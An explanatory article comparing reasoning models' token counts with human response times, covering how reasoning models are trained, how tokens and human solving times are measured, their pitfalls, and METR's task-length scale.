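# Do AI reasoning models use more tokens on the problems that take people longer?

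## Reasoning tokens, human response times and why they are compared

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate text before they give an answer. This text can range from a few lines to many pages, depending on the problem, and researchers measure its length in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Since 2025, several groups have compared these token counts with the time people take on the same problems, to find out whether models write most on the problems that slow people down. Many of their papers call such a match "alignment". Because that word already refers to the effort to make AI systems act on human values, "correspondence" is a clearer term for the degree to which a model's token counts rise and fall with human response times.

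Correspondence between token counts and human response times is measured separately from accuracy. A model that generated exactly 100 tokens for every second people need would have perfect correspondence even if it got every answer wrong. Another model might always be right while writing the same ten tokens every time, so its token counts could not be used to predict human time. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested real models on visual puzzles and found that the ones whose token counts followed human time most closely were not the ones that did best on the hardest puzzles.

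### Tokens and reasoning traces

A token is often a word or part of a word. A language model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer text takes more computation. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat the computation a model puts into a question as directly proportional to the number of reasoning tokens, which are the tokens it generates before its final answer. They average this number over repeated runs because it can vary even when the model and question stay the same. Human response times are measured in seconds, but seconds are a poor measure for models because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the work a problem demands, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

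An ordinary language model tends to answer straight away. Given 38 + 26, it may output only "64". Users can often get better results on hard problems by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A reasoning model doesn't need such a line because it has been trained to write out its steps by default. Its output consists of a reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, followed by the answer. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek put the trace between a pair of markers. The distinction between ordinary and reasoning models has since become less clear. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training that covers both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode.

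A trace can read like a person thinking aloud. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model revisits text it has already generated. But Andrea Gregor de Varda, who studies these models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the actual computation probably doesn't happen in language. Token counts can still measure a model's work if the trace isn't a faithful record of that computation, but only if longer traces go with more work, which researchers also dispute.

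### Training on checkable answers

A language model becomes a reasoning model mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The problems are ones whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such procedure in detail. A preliminary version of the model, called R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. A rule gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping the trace inside its markers. The attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update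 then raises the probability of text like the correct attempts and lowers the probability of text like the wrong ones.

That reward does not depend on length, so a correct attempt of 500 tokens gets the same reward as one of 5,000. Nobody specified how much the model should write on hard or easy problems either. Traces still grew steadily during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while the model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Traces probably grew because longer attempts were correct more often, so training made them more common.

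The developers did limit the length of each attempt, first to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped when they raised the limit. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from thousands of examples that *DeepSeek-R1* describes as showing a conversational, human-aligned thinking process. The model could therefore have learned from how people write out solutions, even though the published training recipe contains no human timings.

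Some newer training recipes do penalize length. The reward for *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a length penalty. In the training that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, the penalty per token is stronger when the user's effort setting is low, so the model partly learns how much to write at each setting. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) ties the penalty to difficulty, penalizing the length of correct attempts less on problems the model rarely solves. A link between tokens and difficulty in such a model is partly a result of this design, although the design measures difficulty by the model's own failure rate, not by the time people need. A match between the model's token counts and human time would still be less surprising than the same match in R1-Zero.

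### Response time as a sign of mental work

Psychologists cannot observe the steps of a calculation in someone's head, but they can measure how long it takes. Response time is the time between seeing a problem and answering it. Researchers have used it as evidence about mental processes since the nineteenth century. In 1868, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders reported how reaction time depends on the number of stimuli a person has to choose between.

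Addition is a simple example. To work out 52 + 23, a person can add the units (2 + 3 = 5) and then the tens (5 + 2 = 7). In 38 + 26, the units come to 14, so the person has to write down the 4, carry the 1, and include it when adding the tens (3 + 2 + 1 = 6). Both problems have a pair of two-digit numbers and a two-digit answer, so reading the problem and entering the result should take about the same time. If people are reliably slower on 38 + 26, the carry is the likely reason.

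Experiments have repeatedly found that people take longer and make more errors when an addition problem needs a carry, according to *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during such sums. The effect does not depend on the size of the answer. *Word problems*, a review of what makes arithmetic questions hard, gives the example of 14 + 9 and 11 + 12. Both make 23, but children and adults take longer on 14 + 9, which needs a carry.

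Response time is a noisy sign of mental work, and arithmetic shows some of the reasons. People differ in skill and age, and they use different strategies for the same sum, as *Looking into the Calculating Mind* points out: some count, some rearrange the numbers, and some remember the result. An average over many people can hide these differences.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the same contrast on two open reasoning models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, counting tokens instead of seconds. They used response times from 60 people on the same arithmetic problems. People were slower on sums with a carry when the problems were written in digits (p = .007), but the difference was not reliable when they were written in words (p = .26). GPT-OSS-120B generated more tokens for carry problems in digits at all three of its effort settings. The smaller model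 did not show the effect reliably. So at least one model's token counts depend on whether a sum has a carry, which is hard to explain if the model merely writes at length about every problem.

### Three forms of the question

Tokens can follow human time in three senses, each stricter than the one before. In the sense of ranking, problems that take people longer also take the model more tokens. In the sense of linearity, every extra second of human time goes with the same number of extra tokens, so a plot of tokens against time is a straight line. In the sense of proportionality, tokens grow by the same factor as time, so a problem that takes people twice as long also takes the model twice as many tokens.

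Invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose that three problems take people 10, 20 and 40 seconds.

| | 10-second problem | 20-second problem | 40-second problem | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 tokens | 310 tokens | 900 tokens | Ranking only |
| Model B | 1,100 tokens | 1,200 tokens | 1,400 tokens | Ranking and linearity |
| Model C | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | All three |

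Model B's token counts fit a straight line perfectly, with a fixed 1,000 tokens plus 10 for each second of human time. Yet human time quadruples from the easiest problem to the hardest, while the model's tokens rise by only 27%. A model might have a fixed overhead like this if, for instance, it restated every problem before starting to solve it. Researchers sometimes treat a linear relationship as a proportional one. Zeller and colleagues describe token use as "directly proportional" to human cognitive load based on a very high R-squared, which measures how well a straight line fits but does not require the line to pass through zero.

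Proportionality has a compact mathematical form. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, write the relation as a power law:

tokens = a × time^b

The constant a depends on the units and on how much the model writes in general. The exponent b describes how token use changes with human response time. If b is 1, tokens grow in proportion to time. If b is 0.5, a problem that takes people four times as long takes the model twice as many tokens, and if b is 2, it takes sixteen times as many.

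Psychologists have long studied relations that pass the ranking test but fail the others. For example, people take longer to decide when they have more options, but each doubling of the number of options adds roughly the same amount of time, so going from four options to eight adds about as much as going from two to four.

Something similar can happen with tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared token counts with the complexity of the questions, without any human data. They wrote 40 seed questions and made 30 versions of each, in which the model had to apply the same operation between one and thirty times. The rank correlation between the number of operations and the average token count was above 0.96 for nine of the ten models they tested, and 0.875 for the weakest. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders agreed completely.

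Zhang and colleagues tested proportionality indirectly. If tokens are proportional to the work involved, a model should use about as many tokens on two unrelated questions in a single prompt as it uses on the two separately. They joined 250 pairs of mathematics questions from different subjects, and the deviations from this rule added up to between 32% and 53% of the expected total, depending on the model. Some pairs may have shared more work than their subject labels suggest, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The deviations were this large even though the same models' token counts ranked easier and harder versions of a question in nearly the right order.

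### What cognitive scientists and evaluators want to know

Cognitive scientists would like a working model of human reasoning that reproduces which problems people find hard as well as which answers they give. Before reasoning models existed, researchers looked for signs of human difficulty in ordinary language models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) summarises some of the results. The "surprisal" of a word, or how improbable a language model rates it in context, predicts how long people take to read it. The prediction improved as language models got better, but this pattern did not hold for larger models trained on more data. On logic problems, a model's probabilities favour its top answer more strongly for the problems people answer quickly.

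A reasoning trace offers a different kind of evidence, because its length can vary with the number of steps in a solution. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues at MIT ask whether neural networks "capture the cognitive demands of human reasoning". A similarity would be interesting partly because developers were not aiming for one. "People who build these models don't care if they do it like humans," Evelina Fedorenko, who led the work, told MIT News. Models and people have very different histories, so if both need more work on the same problems, the cause may lie in the problems or in some constraint that both share. They could still solve the problems in different ways.

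People who evaluate AI systems have a more practical reason to ask. Tokens cost money and take time to generate, so a model that writes at length on easy problems is wasteful. If it writes too little on hard problems, it may stop before it has done the necessary work. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, reports that three reasoning models generated more tokens as puzzles became more complex, but that past a certain complexity they generated fewer, even though they were far from any limit on length. Zhang and colleagues give a smaller example. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked a longer question that required a sum and then a square, and it got the shorter question right less often.

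In both cases the researchers knew which problem was harder because they had built the problems that way. Most problems that people bring to a model don't come with a known difficulty, and human response time is one of the few outside ways to measure it.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two ways to compare effort in people and models. "Registration" is how closely effort follows difficulty from one problem to another. "Allocation" is whether a person or model puts more effort into failed or successful attempts at the same problem. A model can resemble people in registration but differ from them in allocation. Correlations between average token counts and average response times provide evidence only about registration.

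## Counting a model's reasoning tokens

Counting a model's reasoning tokens takes more steps than timing a person on a problem, and several choices along the way can change the count.

### From a prompt to a number

Small additions to a prompt can have a large effect. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a test of how easily suggestions sway AI agents' choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when the task came with a suggested default option. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same neutral instruction to reason step by step, without mentioning length.

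In the same test, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with its effort setting at low as at minimal, and over 100 times as much at medium. In Hu and Wang's experiment, however, the setting hardly changed the length of GPT-OSS's arithmetic traces. If a researcher doesn't choose a setting, the provider applies a default. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that the default was medium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

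The third choice is the sampling temperature. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same trace each time. Hu and Wang used zero. Chen, Peng and colleagues used the developers' recommended values, 0.6 or 1.0, and collected 25 responses to each question. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, used zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 but not for OpenAI's o3, which didn't offer the choice. The trace a model produces at temperature zero is only one of many it could have written, so it doesn't show how much they vary.

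With an open model, researchers count the tokens between the markers around the reasoning trace. With a closed model, they usually take the number that the provider reports. When there is neither a marked trace nor a reported number, some researchers use the length of the whole output instead, as *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) does.

One run is rarely enough to measure how many reasoning tokens a model uses on a problem, because the count varies between runs. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. The longest run on a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. For GPT-5 Mini, the least stable of the three, the standard deviation across runs averaged 38% of the mean. If the runs are independent, the error in an average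 shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so six runs would reduce that 38% to about 16%, and 25 runs would reduce it to about 8%. Any remaining noise in the counts tends to weaken their correlation with human time.

An average can also mislead when the runs fall into two distinct kinds. Moon sent the same AIME problem to Claude Sonnet 5 five times at high effort. The wrong answers used few tokens, while the one correct answer used about 600 times as many as the shortest run, so the mean describes neither kind. Moon averages the runs on each problem before doing any statistics, so five runs on each of 30 problems count as 30 observations, not 150.

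The last step is usually a logarithm. Most traces are fairly short and a few are very long, and on the raw scale those few can dominate a correlation. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios become equal distances, so the step from 100 tokens to 1,000 is as large as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms also turns the power law into a straight line whose slope is the exponent b:

log(tokens) = log(a) + b × log(time)

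Models sometimes skip the reasoning, however, and a count of zero has no logarithm. In Moon's main test, 10 of the 150 calls to Claude Sonnet 5 at its default setting had no positive count of reasoning tokens. Dropping such runs excludes the ones in which the model reasoned least.

### Why researchers don't time the model

A model's running time depends on the hardware, how busy the server is, and how fast the connection is. Moon reports response times only for calls sent one at a time, and leaves out the later calls that overlapped.

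A model can generate more reasoning tokens than another and still finish sooner. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the most reasoning tokens of any model tested, but it took 56 seconds per video while Gemini 2.5 Pro took 61.

### Where the count goes wrong

Models split text into tokens in different ways. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 comparison of models, found about 3 to 3.4 characters per token in open models, so a trace of 10,000 characters could be about 2,900 to 3,300 tokens. Differences in writing style affect the count more. On one AIME problem, a version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 268, partly because GPT-OSS writes in clipped phrases and rechecks its results less.

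A bigger difficulty is that many companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, to stop competitors from training on it. Counting the visible words then measures the length of the summary, not of the reasoning. Nous Research detected these summaries by dividing the number of visible characters by the number of tokens billed. The Gemini models showed about one character per token, which suggests the text had been condensed to a third of its length. OpenAI's models and most Claude models showed about 0.3 characters per token, and their visible text did not get longer as the number of billed tokens grew.

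The provider's reported token count avoids that problem but is hard to check. Nous Research found that some reported counts covered only the summary, while others were larger than the whole output. For o3, Davidson received counts in blocks of 64, which is coarse when the average is about 303. Providers that charge by the token also have a financial reason to overstate the count. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) cites research on profitable misreporting and on billing schemes that would discourage it. Moon matched the reported usage to the charges on the accounts, which rules out bookkeeping errors but cannot show how many tokens the model generated.

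Total output tokens are a good substitute for reasoning tokens when the answer is short. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens, but only 76.7% for GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions at high effort. Including the answer tokens can badly distort a comparison. In an example from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, GPT-5.2 solved a lottery problem with 461 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, about 25 times as many. Their final answers were 562 and 586 tokens long, so Gemini's total output was only about 12 times as long.

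Counting only the tokens between the markers has the opposite weakness, because it misses any reasoning the model does in its answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a small Qwen model with its thinking mode on and off. With the mode off, the model still wrote an average of 1,943 tokens per question. Some of that text was probably reasoning, but a count between the markers would include none of it.

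Output limits cut the longest traces short. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a problem that would need 70,000 and one that would need 140,000 both count as 64,000. Moon used that limit. None of the 360 calls in the main test reached it, but some runs on one problem in a preliminary test did, and ended without an answer. Nous Research avoided truncation by choosing problems that models could solve within 30,000 tokens, which excluded the harder AIME problems. Both truncation and exclusion leave less detail about the hardest problems, which are likely to take people longest.

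Reasoning tokens don't count the work of processing images or running tools. A model processes an image as part of its input, so that processing adds no reasoning tokens. Davidson's problems were pairs of pictures of social media posts, and the analysis had to adjust for input length, which varied between pairs for o3. The visual puzzles of Zeller and colleagues also supplied images. A model that uses a tool to run a ten-line program checking a million cases may use far fewer tokens than one that works through a hundred cases in text.

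Reasoning tokens are harder to compare for agents, which act over several steps, because the number of steps also varies. In the nudging test, GPT-5 at low effort used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step, and a trial could take from 1 to 12 steps. In a revised version of their price study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that one model may need ten times as many turns as another on the same query.

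Finally, a system may make several attempts at once and combine them. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* had GPT-OSS-120B answer each AIME 2025 problem 48 times and took a majority vote. This used about 307,600 tokens per problem, compared with 6,400 for a single attempt. Either figure could measure the model's effort. The larger one reflects the total work, but parallel attempts need not take much longer than one, so the smaller may better match a person's response time.

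### Tokens are not computation

Even a perfect token count would not measure computation exactly, because larger models do more arithmetic for each token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for every parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters does about ten times as much arithmetic per token as one that uses 10 billion.

The cost of a token also rises with the length of the text before it. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each new token requires a comparison with all the earlier ones. If c is the fixed cost of a token and d the added cost for each earlier token, a trace of T tokens costs about

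c × T + d × T² / 2

Suppose that the added computation for a token equals the fixed computation once 10,000 tokens precede it. A trace of 10,000 tokens then takes as much computation as 15,000 tokens at the fixed rate, and a trace of 20,000 takes as much as 40,000, so doubling the trace multiplies the computation by about 2.7. Zhang and colleagues' assumption that computation is directly proportional to tokens is an approximation that gets less accurate as traces get longer. Within one model, the ranking of problems stays the same, since a longer trace always takes more computation. But the exponent b for tokens doesn't apply to computation, because if tokens grew in proportion to human time, computation would grow faster.

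Tokens may also differ in how much processing they need, and *Think Deep, Not Just Long* proposes a way to measure this. A language model is a stack of layers, 36 of them in GPT-OSS-120B, and it normally predicts the next token from the last layer's output alone. Chen, Peng and colleagues converted every layer's output into a prediction and compared it with the final one, using a measure of difference that is zero when two predictions are identical. A token "settles" at the first layer where the difference is 0.5 or less. Tokens that settle in about the last 15% of the layers (layer 31 or later in GPT-OSS-120B) are called deep-thinking tokens, and the deep-thinking ratio is their share of the output.

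Predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while predictions for the results that follow a plus or equals sign settled in late ones. Every token passes through all the layers, so both kinds take about the same amount of arithmetic. The ratio measures how long the prediction keeps changing as the token passes through the layers.

The researchers tested eight model variants on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. They sorted the responses into five groups by length and correlated length with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was −0.594, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often. The correlation was positive in only 3 of the 32 combinations of model and test, all of them with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. When they sorted by deep-thinking ratio instead, the average correlation was +0.687, and only 2 of the 32 correlations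 were negative. Correlations across five group averages are much larger than correlations across single responses would be, so these figures overstate how well either measure predicts whether a particular answer is right.

The negative correlation is a good reason not to treat length as a sign of quality, but it isn't evidence against using length as a sign of difficulty. Models can produce longer traces and make more mistakes on hard questions, and pooling these with easy questions would produce a negative correlation even if extra reasoning never did any harm. The deep-thinking ratio might be a better measure of effort than length, but computing it requires access to a model's internal layers, which companies don't give for closed models. Hu and Wang call the token count a "coarse proxy" and use it anyway, partly because it is standard and allows comparison with earlier work.

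### Within one model and between models

The differences between models are too irregular to correct with a conversion factor. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* lists the total reasoning tokens that each model used on each of nine tests. Dividing by the number of questions gives these averages for four of the tests:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1,090 | 1,160 | 1.1 |
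| AIME (competition mathematics) | 6,480 | 16,570 | 2.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2,950 | 18,280 | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 600 | 23,830 | 40 |

GPT-5.2 wrote the fewest tokens on MMLU-Pro, the test on which Gemini 3 Flash wrote the most, so Gemini 3 Flash is not simply wordier by about the same ratio on every test. This also means the two models' token counts can't both match the order of the tests by human time, whatever that order is. Gemini 3 Flash's larger counts don't show that it did more work, because the models may differ in size and GPT-5.2 ran at a chosen effort setting while Gemini 3 Flash used its built-in one.

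Comparisons within a single model avoid most of this problem. If a model's tokenizer and style together double every count, the logarithms all rise by the same amount, and neither the correlation with human time nor the exponent b changes. Davidson measures each model's counts in that model's own standard deviations, which has a similar effect. On the same pairs of posts, o3 averaged 303 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 898, and Grok 4 averaged 1,600. When the two posts in a pair used the same slur, or neither used one, Gemini's count rose by about 60% of its median and Grok's by about 280%. The rise was between 1.06 and 1.15 standard deviations for all three models.

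Within one model, the remaining errors are those that vary from problem to problem. For example, the model may reach a token limit only on the hardest problems, or use a tool on only some problems.

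## Human solving time as a measure of difficulty, and its limits

Some errors in human response times don't change the order of the problems by time. For example, the order stays the same if a slow web page adds two seconds to every problem, or if a group of participants takes twice as long on all of them. Errors that affect hard problems differently from easy ones are more serious, and several routine choices in timing people can cause them.

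### Recording a response time

Researchers have to decide whom to time. Hu and Wang timed 60 people, while Holmes and Schmitt used the times of only the five fastest solvers of each problem on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, hires professionals to work through software tasks. These "baseliners" had about five years of relevant experience on average (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

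People also need to be told whether to prioritize speed or accuracy. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, baseliners have to work as quickly as possible. They earn a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing sooner than other baseliners. For a few machine learning research tasks, METR instead gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. METR counts all of those tasks as eight hours long, so differences in difficulty between them can appear only in the scores.

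When the timer starts and stops matters most for short problems. METR's usual setup adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt, which is negligible for a two-hour task but would take longer than a two-second task itself. For its 66 shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, METR built a separate web page. The timer starts after the person reads the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer.

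Researchers also differ on whether to include wrong answers. METR averages only the successful attempts. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of how people and models choose the best explanation for a set of facts, included both right and wrong answers. Its correlations between tokens and time did not change significantly without the wrong answers. Wang's study also includes failed attempts, because the time people spend on them is part of what it compares.

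### Averages, outliers and time limits

Suppose five people solve two items without a time limit. Item A takes them 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 seconds, a mean of 14. Item B takes them 15, 25, 35, 50 and 70 seconds, a mean of 39. On average, people take 2.8 times as long on item B.

A single outlier can change the mean a great deal. If a phone call made the slowest person on item B take 700 seconds instead of 70, the mean would rise from 39 seconds to 165, while the median, or middle value, would stay at 35. METR uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back into seconds. The phone call would raise item B's geometric mean from 34 seconds to 54. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean did. In a January 2026 post on the limitations of its method, METR estimated that using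 the ordinary mean would make its task times about 25% longer.

Some researchers discard very long times. This removes times inflated by interruptions such as phone calls, but it also removes the times of people who needed that long, and there are more of them on hard problems. A time limit has the same effect. With a limit of 30 seconds, everyone finishes item A, but only two of the five finish item B. The researcher can average the times of the two who finished, or record 30 seconds for each of the other three and include them in the average.

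| | Item A | Item B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 14 s | 39 s | 2.8 |
| 30-second limit, finishers only | 14 s | 20 s | 1.4 |
| 30-second limit, the rest scored at 30 s | 14 s | 26 s | 1.9 |

Either way, item B's solving time looks much closer to item A's than it is. If a model used 2.8 times as many tokens on item B as on item A, its tokens would grow in proportion to the true human times, and the exponent b would be 1. The shortened times would instead give a b of about 2.9 using only the people who finished, or 1.7 with the others scored at 30 seconds. The model would seem to use far too many tokens on the harder item because the recorded human times were too short.

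A time limit doesn't change the median as long as more than half of the people finish. With a limit of 40 seconds, three people would finish item B and the median would still be 35. With a limit of 30, the researcher would know only that the median is above 30. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use this partial information. It treats an unfinished attempt as a time longer than the limit.

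### What a perfect clock would still miss

Even with no time limit and perfect timing, response time would include more than thinking, because people also have to read the problem and enter an answer. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. In the study of abductive reasoning, item length correlated with response time at r = 0.669, so length alone could account for about 45% of the variation in how long people took.

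Token counts may also rise with the length of a problem, for instance if the model restates it. Longer problems could then produce a correlation between tokens and time even if nobody had to think harder about them. Researchers usually correct for this with a partial correlation, in which they predict response times and token counts from the length of the prompt, subtract the predictions, and correlate what remains. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* did this on a logarithmic scale. The correction can remove too much, because longer problems often contain more facts to reason about, so part of the extra time they take reflects real difficulty.

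People can also trade accuracy for speed. Psychologists often describe a decision as gathering evidence until there is enough to answer. Someone in a hurry settles for less evidence, answers sooner and makes more mistakes. Suppose people spend 20 seconds on each of two problems, but 95% of them get the first one right and only 60% the second. The second problem is harder, even though the times are equal. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that accuracy was significantly related to human response times on logic problems. It therefore compared people with language models separately on the problems that both got right and those that both got wrong.

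On very hard problems, people may guess or give up, so a problem that looks hopeless may take them less time than one that looks merely difficult. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR's payments gave baseliners who were stuck a financial reason to guess quickly or switch to a task where they expected to earn more. On the short tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, compared with only 286 of 558 on the longer ones. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes the times because people could abandon a task, most had to stop at about eight hours, and only the successful attempts entered the average.

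How long a problem takes depends heavily on the solver's expertise. When METR had contractors fix problems in one of its own software repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. A uniform slowdown would not matter much for a correlation, but this one varied between problems. On one simple fault a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor 81, while on a harder one a maintainer took 20 minutes and a contractor 113. The harder fix took four times as long as the simple one for the maintainer but only 1.4 times as long for the contractor, whose solution to it was poor. Much of the contractors' time probably went into learning the code, which they had to do for both problems.

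People use different strategies on reasoning problems, as they do on sums. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, discuss a game in which a player sees three coloured shapes and a short message, such as "red", and must work out which shape another player means. When two of the shapes are red, the player can guess, or can reason about which message a speaker would have chosen for each shape. In an earlier experiment with 51 people, a statistical model classified about 30% of players as taking the messages literally, 56% as doing one step of such reasoning, and 14% as doing two. These results don't include solving times, but if guessers answer faster than reasoners, the average time depends on the proportion of each.

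In their own experiment, Duff and colleagues found that people who kept looking longer for a strategy played differently from those who didn't. Some earlier studies found that players improved slightly over the rounds. An item may therefore take longer at the start of a test than at the end, so researchers usually shuffle the order for each person.

Some problems are hard only because people lack the knowledge, and more time doesn't help. Someone who never learned the year of a battle can say so in three seconds, so the question counts as easy by response time even if most people fail it. If people are allowed to look the answer up, the time measures how long the search takes. METR's tasks include finding simple facts on Wikipedia, which takes people about a minute, while a model that learned the fact in training may need no reasoning tokens. Even on METR's more technical tasks, people spent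 over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had forgotten, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

### Other ways to measure difficulty

The simplest alternative to time is the share of people who fail. It counts the mistakes that response times leave out, and researchers can calculate it from old, untimed test results. But it is little help in comparing problems that nearly everyone solves or that nobody solves. On METR's shortest tasks, 95% of attempts succeeded, so failure rates could hardly separate one task from another, although the times ranged from about one to 30 seconds.

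If a question has no agreed right answer, researchers can measure how much people's answers differ using entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers are evenly split. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on invented words, and measured both entropy and mean response time. OpenAI's o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on questions with higher entropy and on those with longer mean response times, but the results did not support a general pattern across models.

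According to Hick's law, response time rises linearly with the entropy of the possible responses. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* tested this on nearly four million response times, using entropies from Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The R-squared was 0.87 on a logarithmic scale. That figure includes variation that the statistical model attributed to differences between groups in the data, so entropy alone explains less than 87% of the variation.

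Item response theory, which test designers use for school examinations, estimates difficulty and ability together. In its simplest form, the probability p that a person solves an item depends on the gap between the two:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Someone whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and someone whose ability is one unit below has a 27% chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of who solved what. If only strong students attempt item X and only weak students attempt item Y, the two items may have the same failure rate even though X is harder. Item response theory can identify X as the harder one, provided that both groups also attempted some of the same other items.

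The method needs many answers, and its scale has no natural unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models in a similar way, can combine many different tests because it doesn't depend on an outside measure such as human time. This also makes its numbers harder to interpret.

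A third approach uses no data from people and counts the smallest number of steps in a solution. In a sliding-block puzzle such as Rush Hour, a computer can find the fewest moves exactly. Zhang and colleagues similarly counted the operations in their questions. The count is not affected by noise, guessing or boredom, but it works only for problems with clearly defined steps, and it leaves out the effort of finding the solution. For example, a chess problem with a two-move answer may take an hour to solve, while a long multiplication has many steps but requires no search.

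Human time has some advantages over all of these. An hour is the same unit for a crossword and a programming task, and researchers can time people on almost any kind of problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls METR's use of human time the most useful framework for making test results intuitive. Cotra now works at METR, but the point is fair because "a task that takes an expert five hours" is much easier to picture than a difficulty of 1.7.

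The times are also fairly reliable when enough people contribute to them. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* argues that a single response time may be noisy, but averaging over many people and tasks can help isolate difficulty. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms.

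Suppose that a set of puzzles has the same amount of noise and that the true times have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of the puzzles lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. If one person solves each puzzle, the share of the variation in the times that reflects real differences between puzzles is

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.78²) ≈ 0.29

With four people per puzzle, the noise term shrinks to a quarter, and the share rises to 0.62. With 60 people, the share is 0.96. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If everyone has to read a long text, or many people give up on the same hard problem, the resulting error stays in the average no matter how many people take part.

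### METR's scale of task lengths

METR uses human time as a scale for AI progress. Its baseliners complete a task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model's odds of success on a 15-minute task are 4 to 1, or 80%. On a two-hour task the odds are 1 to 2, or 33%. These values are invented but realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was typically four to six times shorter than h.

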